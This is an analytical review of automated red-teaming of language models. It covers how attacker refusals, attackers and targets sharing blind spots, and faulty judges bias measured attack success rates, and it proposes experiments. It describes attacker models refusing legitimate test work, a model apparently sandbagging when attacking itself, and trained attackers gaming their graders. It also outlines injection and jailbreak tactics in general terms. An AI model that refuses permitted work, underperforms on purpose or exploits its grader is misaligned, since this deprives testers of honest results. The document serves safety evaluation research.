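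Refusal rates from a related task suggest that newer models aren't necessarily more willing. In the hacking evaluation of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), GPT-5 refused 6% of runs, GPT-5.1 refused 33% and GPT-5.4 refused 56%. Claude Opus 4 refused none, Opus 4.5 refused 14% and Opus 4.6 refused 10%. Each figure comes from 36 to 127 runs, and breaking into computers is a different task from writing prompts for another model.

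The security firm Dreadnode has a red-teaming agent that chooses attacks, runs them and reports the results. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (May 2026), Dreadnode's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda reports that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treats the goal as harmful. According to the article, highly safety-trained models decline work on self-harm and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge.

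The paper behind this account, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), reports that the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 goals, with a success rate of about 85%. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that the agent will misread a goal or choose a poor strategy, but not refusals. The claim about topics is plausible, but it therefore rests on one practitioner's experience. Help Net Security adds that Dreadnode's full evaluations of child safety and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were still in progress.

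### How refusals distort the result

If an attacker always refuses the same goals, asking again doesn't help, and the target's failures on those goals become a blind spot. Random refusals do much less harm. If the attacker refuses one attempt in four at random, the developer gets 7,500 attempts instead of 10,000, but the chance of finding a failure that appears once in a thousand attempts is still 99.9%.

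*BioFirewall* (2026) found uneven refusals in another task, in which language models screened genetic sequences for danger. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to screen 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins but only 18 of 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 57 and 37 respectively, while Claude Haiku 4.5 screened everything. The accuracy figures for Opus and Sonnet therefore cover only the sequences they agreed to screen, among which the toxin stand-ins are underrepresented.

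The same selection can distort an attack success rate. Suppose a developer has four topics with 100 goals each, and the attacker gets one attempt at each goal. It attempts every goal in two topics, where the target fails 10% of the time, but only 15% of the goals in the other two, where the target fails 30% of the time.

| Topics | Goals | Attempted | Failures found | Failures if it attempted every goal |
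|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two it accepts | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| The two it mostly refuses | 200 | 30 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 230 | 29 | 80 |

The true failure rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. If the developer counts the attacker's refusals as failed attacks, the measured rate is 29 out of 400, or 7.25%. Dropping the refusals gives 29 out of 230, or 12.6%. Both methods make the target look safer than it is, and most of the failures they miss are in the topics where it is weakest.

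Counting refusals as failed attacks can only make the rate too low. Dropping them can cause an error in either direction. For topics of equal size, let a be the share of a topic's goals that the attacker attempts and f the target's failure rate on that topic. Then

rate after dropping refusals = true rate + covariance(a, f) / average of a.

In the example, the covariance is −0.0425 and the average of a is 0.575, so the error is −7.4 percentage points. If the target instead failed 30% of the time on the accepted topics and 10% on the refused ones, dropping refusals would give an estimate of 27.4%, which is too high. Such an overestimate could easily occur, since developers may have trained the attacker and the target to be careful about the same subjects. The error disappears only if refusals are uncorrelated with the target's weaknesses.

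Reporting each topic separately avoids much of the distortion. The developer would see failure rates of 10% and 30%, which average to the true 20%. However, the 30% rate comes from only 30 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. Applying that rate to the whole topic also assumes that the goals the attacker accepted are typical. If it accepted only the mildest, the rate is a poor guide to the rest. Without that assumption, the data show only that the overall rate lies between 7.25%, if every refused attack would have failed, and 49.75%, if every one would have succeeded. If the attacker refuses every goal in a topic, the failure rate for that topic can't be calculated from the data.

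### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record open refusals separately and keep them from reaching the target, as Owiredu-Ashley's software does. Developers can then pass the refused goals to another attacker or to a person. Silent refusals and drift are harder to catch, because a person or model has to check whether each message pursues its goal. That check takes extra human attention or computing time, and a safety-trained model may refuse to do it too.

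Developers can also use a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Jones and colleagues used one as their attacker, and Wallace and colleagues used one as the prompted attacker they tested at OpenAI. A helpful-only attacker avoids the most direct cause of refusal and keeps the skill of a leading model. But anyone who obtained the model could ask it directly for dangerous help, so companies have good reason to restrict access, and outside testers may have to use ordinary versions. The refusal rates of base models suggest that skipping the final safety training might not remove every refusal.

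Specially trained attackers can learn both to comply and to attack well. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker rarely refused, but the study doesn't report how often the same Llama model refused before fine-tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Reinforcement learning can also reduce refusals, but not on topics where the attacker always refuses, because there are no attacks to reward. It also tends to make attacks less varied, and at the scale of GPT-Red it is very expensive.

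A trained attacker model is also useful to real attackers. Liu and colleagues propose requiring people to accept terms of use before downloading the models, and using safety classifiers to monitor the models' inputs and outputs. They also suggest adding instructions to refuse requests that look like the attacker's training prompts, which would bring back the refusals that make a model a poor attacker. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts but announced the release of the attacker model. Withholding the prompts offers limited protection, since anyone with the model can generate new ones.

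The simplest option is to choose an existing model that complies. Prompt changes didn't make Llama reliable enough for *ATTCK-R*, so the project used only Qwen 3 attackers. Tava's attacker was also a Qwen model. If many teams rely on the same few compliant models, their tests may all miss the same failures.

A more willing attacker may also be a weaker one. In *MultiTurnPSB*, the GPT-4o-mini attacker never refused, but it turned only 0.2% of conversations that began with the lowest harm score into full violations by the Claude target. The Claude attacker managed 4.9% despite its refusals. (It was attacking a copy of itself, which might have helped.)

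Hofer and colleagues measured the effect of a weaker attacker by replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of injections written for a single task fell from 44.6% to 36.6%. When one injection had to work across many tasks, the rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. The team attributes the gap to capability, but GPT-5-mini also refused more often than GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of refusal.

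A developer could use the stronger model wherever it cooperates and give the refused goals to a more compliant one. This would test every topic, but the weaker attacker would handle the most sensitive goals. A low success rate on biological weapons, for example, might then reflect the attacker's lack of skill rather than the target's resistance. To tell the difference, the developer would have to run both attackers on goals that both accept.

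## Weaknesses the attacker and target have in common

An attacker that accepts every goal can still miss failures because it is too similar to the target. The two models often come from the same base model, training data or developer's training pipeline. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-Red against other OpenAI models and used it to help train GPT-5.6. Whether a shared origin hides failures depends on what the two models have in common.

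Suppose the target, an assistant that summarises articles, obeys Welsh instructions hidden in them. The attacker model may have the same weakness and would also obey such an instruction if asked to summarise the article containing it. The attacker may also never propose the attack, because it hardly ever writes in Welsh. Or it may write a Welsh instruction that the assistant obeys, but mistake the reply for an ordinary summary and try something else.

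Sharing a weakness with the target doesn't make the attacker less likely to write a prompt that exploits it, or the judge less likely to notice when the prompt works. The overlap can even help, since the developer can test attacks on a copy of the attacker and then try the successful ones on the real target.

Attacks carry over between models, including models from different developers. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that learns which instructions lead to successful attacks. After training only against Meta's Llama-3, its more aggressive version had a success rate of 55.5% against a Mistral model, compared with 25.2% for WildTeaming, an existing method that relies on random sampling. With the two models swapped, the rates were 25.4% and 8.8%. This suggests that training against one model can help an attacker succeed against another,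 but it doesn't measure how well an attacker's own weaknesses predict those of its target, because both models were targets in this test.

A target's failure stays hidden from the developer only if the attacker never writes the prompt that causes it or the judge doesn't recognise it. The second problem is easier to repair, because the target's answer is still in the log and another judge can score it. Rescoring can't find an attack that the attacker never wrote. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran two attackers with a series of different judges guiding the search, and a separate judge scored the results afterwards. When that judge scored only the attempt that the guiding judge had ranked highest, better guiding judges led to more successes. When it scored all 25 attempts at each goal, the choice of guiding judge made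 almost no difference, because the attackers had written successful prompts either way.

### The argument for a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is a class of failures that the attacker misses because of something it has in common with the target. The argument for their existence is that an attacker's proposals reflect what it learned in training, and related models learned similar things, so both models will miss some of the target's failures.

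In the Welsh example, the cause could be a gap in the developer's training data. If the data contain little Welsh, the target may have had no practice at ignoring injected instructions in that language. An attacker trained on the same data will rarely write in Welsh, so it will probably miss the weakness.

The argument therefore holds only if the gap that makes the target fail also limits the attacker. The target could instead fail for a reason that doesn't affect what the attacker writes.

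How much a shared gap costs depends on the correlation between the two models' shortcomings. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two checkers that look for the same failures. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) ).

If two checkers each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, 1% of failures get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

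| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less accurate second checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its misses are less correlated with the first checker's. At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker is only as useful as an independent one that misses 55% of failures.

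Suppose all possible prompts are divided into classes. The target fails on 10% of the classes, and the attacker never writes prompts from 10% of them. If the two sets are independent, the attacker can find up to 90% of the classes on which the target fails. If their correlation is 0.5, it can find at most 45%, however many attempts it makes. There appears to be no published estimate of this correlation for any attacker and target, so the case for shared blind spots rests on indirect evidence.

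### How far training determines the proposals

If a model's attacks reflect what it learned to write, models from different families should write different attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a guard model trained to detect indirect prompt injections using attacks written by two Anthropic models. The guard caught 99.2% of attacks from those two models but only 85.5% of attacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The target was the same in both cases.

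The paper considers the 85.5% a good result because it means that the guard mainly detects an attack's content and doesn't depend on one attacker's style. That is fair, and it implies that most attacks from the two families have a lot in common. The gap of 14 percentage points suggests that GPT-5.4-mini also writes some attacks that the Anthropic models rarely write. However, all the unfamiliar attackers in the test came from other developers. An unfamiliar Anthropic model might have produced a similar gap, in which case the difference in family wouldn't be the cause.

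The comparison also left out two types of attack that had shown rates of only 0–2% on each of eight models. Leaving them out made sense for testing the guard, since there was almost nothing to detect. But a different attacker would have been most informative about blind spots in those cases.

Better evidence for the premise comes from attacks that people found first. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated attackers don't naturally produce some human strategies, such as past-tense framing and splitting a request into parts, though these work on many models once discovered. This comes close to a documented shared blind spot, because the targets had the weakness and the attackers didn't propose the attack. But the blind spot was common to language models in general, so an attacker from another family wouldn't have helped much. It also doesn't last once people publish a strategy, because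 developers can describe it in the attacker's instructions and later models may learn it from their training data.

An attacker's proposals also depend on the information it receives during the run. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) divided the attacker's work between a critic, which explains why the last attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. Within each comparison, the same underlying model played critic, proposer and target. In one version, the critic was a separate session that received a record of the failed attempt. In another, the team asked the target, in the session where it had just resisted the attack, to explain why the attack had failed.

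The target's own diagnosis raised the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded from 57.3% to 63.2%, with the proposer kept separate in both versions. The gain was larger for hidden instructions (7.4 percentage points) than for direct requests (2.9), probably because a summary of a long task leaves out details that explain the failure. Removing the target's reasoning from its session lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 points, depending on the model and the kind of attack.

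In one category of direct requests to a coding agent based on GPT-5.1, the attacker never succeeded with feedback from a separate critic but succeeded on every task with the target's own diagnosis. A developer using the separate critic would have recorded no failures in that category. The same model played every role both times, so lineage can't explain the difference. This is an extreme example, since the categories are small and the separate critic did better in some of them. Still, it shows that an attacker can find no failures because of poor feedback, even when its model can write the attack.

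The first premise is therefore only partly true. Training affects which attacks a model tends to write, but instructions and feedback can lead it to write others.

### Whether related models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, which they named chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models will often give the same answer simply because both are right, so CAPA removes the agreement that independent models would reach anyway:

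κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o).

If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and n is the number of options, then

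expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1).

The first part is the chance that both models are right. The rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, assuming each spreads its mistakes evenly across the wrong options.

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and always put full confidence in one option. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they actually give the same answer to 76% of the questions, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A κ of 0 would mean they agree only as often as two independent models with the same accuracy, and a negative κ would mean they agree less often.

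Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

These results come from multiple-choice questions. The team also tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A red-teamer may therefore fail to recognise a target's failures when it shares the same weaknesses. None of the experiments involved writing attacks, though, and two models that choose the same wrong answer on a chemistry test might still have very different ideas about how to trick a chatbot.

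Later research supports the general finding and adds that related models are modestly more likely to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, this would happen a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed about 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for features such as size and accuracy. On a second benchmark, with 71 models, the difference was 2.2 points. When both were wrong, a Llama model that handles images gave the same answer as the text-only model it came from 97% of the time. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often.

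*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The measure exaggerates the models' similarity, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that the developer hardly matters. Error is defined as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models, so the correlation partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although they would share no false belief.

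Overall, the second premise is well supported for factual questions, but it doesn't apply mainly to models from the same family. If capable models from different developers make similar mistakes, a rival's model used as an attacker may be less independent of the target than the developer expects.

### Overlap in safety failures

Mistakes in a knowledge test are only a substitute for safety failures, which Munshi and colleagues compared directly. Besides their main experiments, they ran shorter searches of 3,000 queries on five other models, using the same grid of 625 cells. Three of the models came from Anthropic (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6), and the others were Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. For each pair, the team calculated the Jaccard similarity:

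overlap = cells in both models' sets / cells in at least one of the two sets.

| Pairs | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two Anthropic models (three pairs) | 0.48–0.55 |
| An Anthropic model and one of the others (six pairs) | 0.53–0.56 |
| Llama and Mistral | 0.69 |

The Anthropic models' failures overlapped slightly less with each other than with those of the two non-Anthropic models, and the largest overlap was between models from different companies. This is evidence against a simple rule that models from the same family fail in the same places.

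The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the overlap figures may not describe failures. Munshi and colleagues counted how many models failed in each cell. Exactly one model failed in 64 cells, two in 43, three in 28, four in 30 and all five in 28. These counts imply an average overlap between pairs of about 0.42, which is lower than the published figure for any pair. The published figures must therefore come from a different set of cells, probably every cell that the searches filled, including those where the answer was harmless. Which cells a search fills depends partly on the attacker. All the searches used GPT-5-Mini to rewrite prompts, so similar maps may partly reflect how it rewrites them. The size of the Llama and Mistral maps also varied widely over the three runs, which makes the 0.69 figure uncertain.

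The cells without a recorded failure are even harder to interpret. The paper lists 296 cells in which no model failed and 193 in which at least one did, which leaves 136 of the 625 unaccounted for. The searches filled on average only 19% to 28% of the grid for each target model. Some of the 296 cells may be safe, but others may be ones for which GPT-5-Mini never produced a prompt. In those cells, the results would not distinguish a failure shared by all five models from safety.

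Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* that models from the same family generally had similar patterns of vulnerability across conversation styles.

Both studies compare models as targets. They can show that two models are vulnerable to the same attacks, but a shared vulnerability does not by itself cause an attacker to miss those attacks. Even an overlap of 1.0 between an attacker and its target would not show whether the attacker would write those attacks or recognise when they succeed.

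### Whether a model can find its own weaknesses

The most doubtful premise is that the gap behind the target's failure also limits the attacker. A model can generate an attack that it is unable to resist. For example, most language models are trained on a lot of fiction and can easily write a request that poses as part of a novel. If the target's safety training contained few such requests, it may comply with one. An attacker with the same training could still write the request and would identify the answer as harmful.

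Experiments in which a model attacks a copy of itself show that it can find a large share of the copy's failures. Perez and colleagues found thousands of failures using Gopher as both attacker and target. In Kang and colleagues' best set-up, a separate session of the same model succeeded on 63.2% of tasks overall.

The same study shows that an experiment could easily exaggerate the effect of lineage by comparing an outside attacker with a target that attacks itself in the same session. When the target's own session had to write the next attack as well as diagnose the last one, the overall success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%. But in one set-up with GPT-5.1, the target refused only 3.6% of tasks, and its success rate on direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues call this pattern consistent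 with sandbagging (performing below one's ability) but make no claim about intent. Since the same model wrote the attacks in both versions, the difference comes from its role and from what was already in the conversation rather than from lineage.

The attacks on the remaining 37% of tasks may have failed because the target was robust, or because it had a weakness that no copy of the model would try to exploit. The team would have needed a proposer from another model family to tell which.

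The premise is more plausible when the failure comes from missing or false knowledge. Suppose the target tells users that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. A related attacker that makes the same error has no special reason to ask about them, and if it does, it will accept the answer as correct. Goel and colleagues measured correlated errors of this kind. In a test for refusals, by contrast, the goal usually specifies the harm, so the attacker doesn't have to discover it.

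The Welsh example falls between the two. One sentence in the attacker's prompt would remove the blind spot, but somebody has to think of adding it, and a developer who asks a related model for suggestions may not receive that one.

### Lineage or lack of skill

An attacker can also miss failures because it isn't skilled enough. This is easy to confuse with a shared blind spot, because the attacker available to a developer is often an older or smaller relative of the target. If it finds few failures, the cause could be a blind spot it shares with the target, a lack of skill, or both.

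Panfilov and colleagues measured the effect of skill in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers came from five families of open models, and the targets also included commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team first trained the attackers not to refuse, so that a reluctant attacker wouldn't look like a weak one. Each pair worked on 50 harmful goals, using up to four established attack methods. A pair's success rate was the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked, under whichever method did best.

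Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, and the relationship was almost linear. Success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of the test, including psychology. For any single target, the team related success to the capability gap, which they defined as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

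where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ). Their median fit over the targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The table applies this formula to three invented pairs.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted share of goals on which an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% |

An attacker that scores 20 points below its target should succeed on only about a tenth of the goals, even if the two models share no blind spots. Replacing it with a stronger model from another developer would raise the success rate sharply, and someone might attribute the increase to the change of model family rather than to the new attacker's greater capability.

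The fit is far from perfect. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, so the team left them out of the median. Heavy safety training can evidently outweigh a difference in general ability. The scores also measure skill at writing attacks only roughly, particularly for attackers trained to write them.

The 600 pairs include many in which attacker and target belong to the same family, but the main analysis doesn't compare these with other pairs of similar capability. One could use the same data to fit the curve for each target and check whether attackers from the target's own family fall below it. This would reveal a general handicap, but not a blind spot that makes attackers miss only a few failures, because the success rate measures how many goals an attacker reached, not which weaknesses it missed.

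Stronger attackers succeed more often, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models also make more similar mistakes. A developer testing a leading model may therefore have to choose between a strong attacker that resembles it and a weaker one that differs more. The weaker attacker may still be useful. In another of Goel and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. In red-teaming, the benefit depends on whether the weaker attacker can turn an unusual idea into a working attack.

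### The nearest thing to a direct test

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) came closest to comparing related and unrelated attackers. The target was Google's Gemma-3-12B, working as an agent on tasks such as paying bills and sending messages. One attacker was also Gemma-3-12B, and the other was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Both used indirect prompt injections and the same attack method, which rewards an attack for moving the target further along a harmful sequence of actions, even if the target never completes it.

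The Gemma attacker succeeded on 23.8% of the test cases and the Qwen attacker on 29.3%, averaged over four kinds of work. The Qwen attacker also moved the target further along the harmful sequence, on average 45.2% of the way compared with 38.2%. Zhu and Yang concluded that an attacker's ability to find weaknesses matters more than whether it comes from the target's own model family, though they had initially considered a same-family attacker a sensible default.

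Zhu and Yang's result doesn't support the idea that a related attacker has an advantage. The related attacker did worse, which could be because it shares a blind spot with the target or because it is a weaker attacker in general. We can't tell which without knowing how well both attackers do against other targets. Zhu and Yang tested the Qwen attacker on a second target, the small model Qwen3-4B, where it succeeded on 41.8% of cases, but they didn't test the Gemma attacker on that target.

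Testing the Gemma attacker on Qwen3-4B would have helped separate attacker skill from the effect of sharing a family with the target. The Qwen attacker led by 5.5 points on Gemma. If that lead came only from skill, it should be about the same on Qwen3-4B, and the Gemma attacker should succeed on about 36% of cases there. A higher success rate would suggest that each attacker does worse against its own family, and a lower one that each does better.

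The method would have limited even a complete comparison of this kind. Both attackers refined the same six strategy templates, which people had written in advance, so the experiment could show little about which families of attack each model would fail to generate on its own. The test set was also small, with only 14 cases for one of the four kinds of work and 16 for another. And because the results are average success rates, they would not show whether the Gemma attacker found failures that the Qwen attacker missed, or the reverse.

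No published experiment seems to have compared attackers from the target's model family with equally capable attackers from other families and recorded which failures each missed. The claim that related attackers have special blind spots is plausible but untested.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment would have to pair every attacker with every target and measure coverage, the share of the target's known failures that the attacker found. The invented coverage figures below show why one target isn't enough.

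| | Target from family A | Target from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from family A | 60% | 70% |
| Attacker from family B | 55% | 45% |

On the first target, the related attacker does better, 60% against 55%, so a study that stopped there would conclude that lineage does no harm. But attacker A is simply the stronger model. To remove the effect of skill, researchers can compare the two related pairs with the two unrelated ones:

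effect of lineage = ½ × [ (60 + 45) − (70 + 55) ] = −10 percentage points.

Each attacker and each target appears once on each side of the subtraction, so differences in attacker skill and target robustness cancel out if their effects add up. The remaining difference is a loss of 10 points when attacker and target are related. With only two families, one unusual pairing could produce the whole effect, so a real study would need several families, with attackers of different ability in each.

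Measuring coverage requires a list of failures that doesn't depend on the attackers under test. Researchers could plant weaknesses in the targets, as in a test of rewards for variety, and collect other failures from people and from search programs that use no language model. They would then check which attackers found each failure. A shared blind spot would show up as a group of failures that unrelated attackers find but related attackers of equal skill miss.

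All other conditions should be the same for every attacker, including the number of attempts, the instructions and the feedback. Each attacker should work in a session separate from the target's. The researchers would record refusals separately. People, or a judge from a model family outside the experiment, would score all the target's answers, including those the attacker had dismissed. The researchers could then compare these scores with the attacker's own assessments to tell whether it never proposed a successful attack or proposed one but didn't recognise that the target had failed.

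"Related" would also need a more exact meaning, because two models can have the same base model but different safety training, or the same safety training but different base models. If the blind spot comes from the base model, different safety training won't remove it. If it comes from the safety training, a developer could build an independent attacker from the same base model at moderate cost.

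A smaller experiment could test the mechanism. Researchers could train one version of a small model on data without any Welsh and another on the same data with Welsh added. They would then have both attack another copy trained without Welsh, without suggesting a language to either. If only the version trained on Welsh found failures in that language, the gap in the training data would be the reason the other version missed them.

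## Failures the judge does not reward

A trained attacker learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. If the judge can't recognise some kind of harm, attacks that cause it get no reward, and the attacker gradually stops writing them. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless kind of answer, the attacker learns to elicit more of those answers. A faulty judge therefore miscounts failures and also changes which ones the attacker looks for.

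### One round of training with a faulty judge

The following numbers are invented. The goal is again to make the article-summarising assistant recommend daily exercise, and the attacker writes 16 attacks. Four are in Welsh and succeed, but the assistant also gives its advice in Welsh, which the judge can't read, so the judge records them as failures. Another four fail because the assistant only warns the user that the article contains a hidden instruction to "exercise daily". The judge finds those words in the answers and records them as successes. It scores the other eight correctly.

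The judge records six successes, so under the GRPO formula each rewarded attack has an advantage of +1.29 and each unrewarded one −0.77. Suppose one round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attack by exp(0.5 × that kind's average advantage), then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Kind of attack | Really worked | Judge recorded | Average advantage | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
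| In Welsh | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | −0.77 | 25% | 16% |
| Draws only a warning | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +1.29 | 25% | 44% |
| Other | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | −0.26 | 50% | 40% |

Before the round, the recorded success rate of 37.5% is correct only because the two errors cancel out. Afterwards, the recorded rate is 54% and the true rate is 26%. With an accurate judge, the Welsh attacks would have grown to 44% and both rates would have risen to 54%.

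Anyone who reads the recorded successes will soon notice the harmless warnings, but the Welsh attacks are harder to find because they are logged as failures. After enough rounds, the attacker hardly writes in Welsh any more, so a better judge would find few such attacks in the latest log and would have to rescore the logs from early in training.

This effect depends on training. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge guiding attackers whose weights stayed fixed, the attackers wrote equally effective prompts, and only the choice of the best prompt got worse.

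### Rewards for false successes

Some of the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained at OpenAI exploited their grader. In one example, the target's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checks the answer. The attacker asks, in Chinese, for a reply in Chinese, and the program records a violation, although the rule was hardly meant to prevent Chinese answers. The team says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. One of its tests of GPT-5.6 used attacks from a training run that specialised in these cases, so a good score on that test may partly show that the model has learned how the grader applies the rules.

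OpenAI's checks for invalid attacks and its jailbreak filters block other shortcuts. For example, without the filter against requests to translate forbidden text, the attacker could supply dangerous text itself and earn a high score for an answer that gave it no new information.

A judge can also credit the wrong failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards of financial-services models at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. From the successes recorded by their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, they picked out 274 where the judge's written explanation suggested a mismatch with the attacker's goal. One author reviewed them and found that none had achieved the goal. Such an answer may still be harmful. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to get a cake recipe, and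 the target reveals someone's email address and phone number instead. Rewarding that leak teaches the attacker to ignore its assigned goal.

Because the team selected suspicious cases, the 274 don't show how common the error is. The researchers also caution that a judge's mistake doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. To prove that, they would have to show that wrongly credited attacks became more common during training.

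Even a small false-positive rate matters when an attacker makes many attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success on 63% of goals. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

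For that study, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of them harmful, according to the paper's counts (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). Four other judges did little better than chance on balanced samples of these answers. But the samples left out answers that the first judge had not flagged, such as plain refusals, so the result provides little evidence about the judges' accuracy on ordinary logs.

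### Harm that the judge misses

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only flagged answers, so the study can't show how many failures its first judge missed. Other studies have measured misses directly. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of the target's answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A target with an unusual style might therefore look safer than it is, and an attacker in training would get less reward for provoking answers in that style.

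*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities instead of writing an assessment. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other classifiers, at comparable settings, missed 10.9% and 12.4%. The paper calls this a shared blind spot, but similar miss rates alone don't show that the classifiers miss the same answers.

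None of these results shows whether an attacker abandons a kind of harm during training when the judge misses it. The closest evidence comes from *There are Levels to It* (2025), which used different guard models (classifiers that detect harmful text) to reward an attacker. Stronger guard models generally produced better attackers. That fits the mechanism, but it doesn't show which failures the weaker guard models caused their attackers to miss.

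### Agreement among three judges

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley measured how reliable the judges were. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable help). The median was the final score, and a median of 4 or more counted as a jailbreak. The same three models were the targets. Each target had one conversation for each of five goals, which gave 15 conversations and about 336 judgements.

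Four conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. All three judges gave the decisive answer in each at least a 4, and three of the four answers received a 5 from every judge. The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. For example, when GPT-5.2 declined to write a phishing email, Gemini gave it a 2 for acknowledging the context of the request, and the other two judges gave it a 1.

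Owiredu-Ashley argues that the median prevented false positives and false negatives by individual judges. But no person labelled the answers, so the study can show when the judges disagreed but not which of them was right. Four jailbreaks are also too few to establish that judges generally agree on serious failures. Each judge received only the latest answer, so all three could have missed harmful help that a target gave in small pieces over several turns.

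The attacker never received the judges' scores, so they couldn't affect its next message. The judges affected the search only by ending a conversation once they had declared a jailbreak.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. They say a valid comparison requires conceptual coherence, meaning the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and measurement validity, meaning the rates estimate those quantities accurately.

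To meet the coherence condition, researchers have to specify what counts as a failure, which goals they sample from, what the attacker may do, and how they combine several attempts into one result. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, whereas the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

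A comparison can be coherent and still fail because of the judge. If α is the target's true failure rate, the expected recorded rate is

recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In the paper's example, two targets both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One target has a recorded rate of 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first target's answers, but 90% and 30% on the second's.

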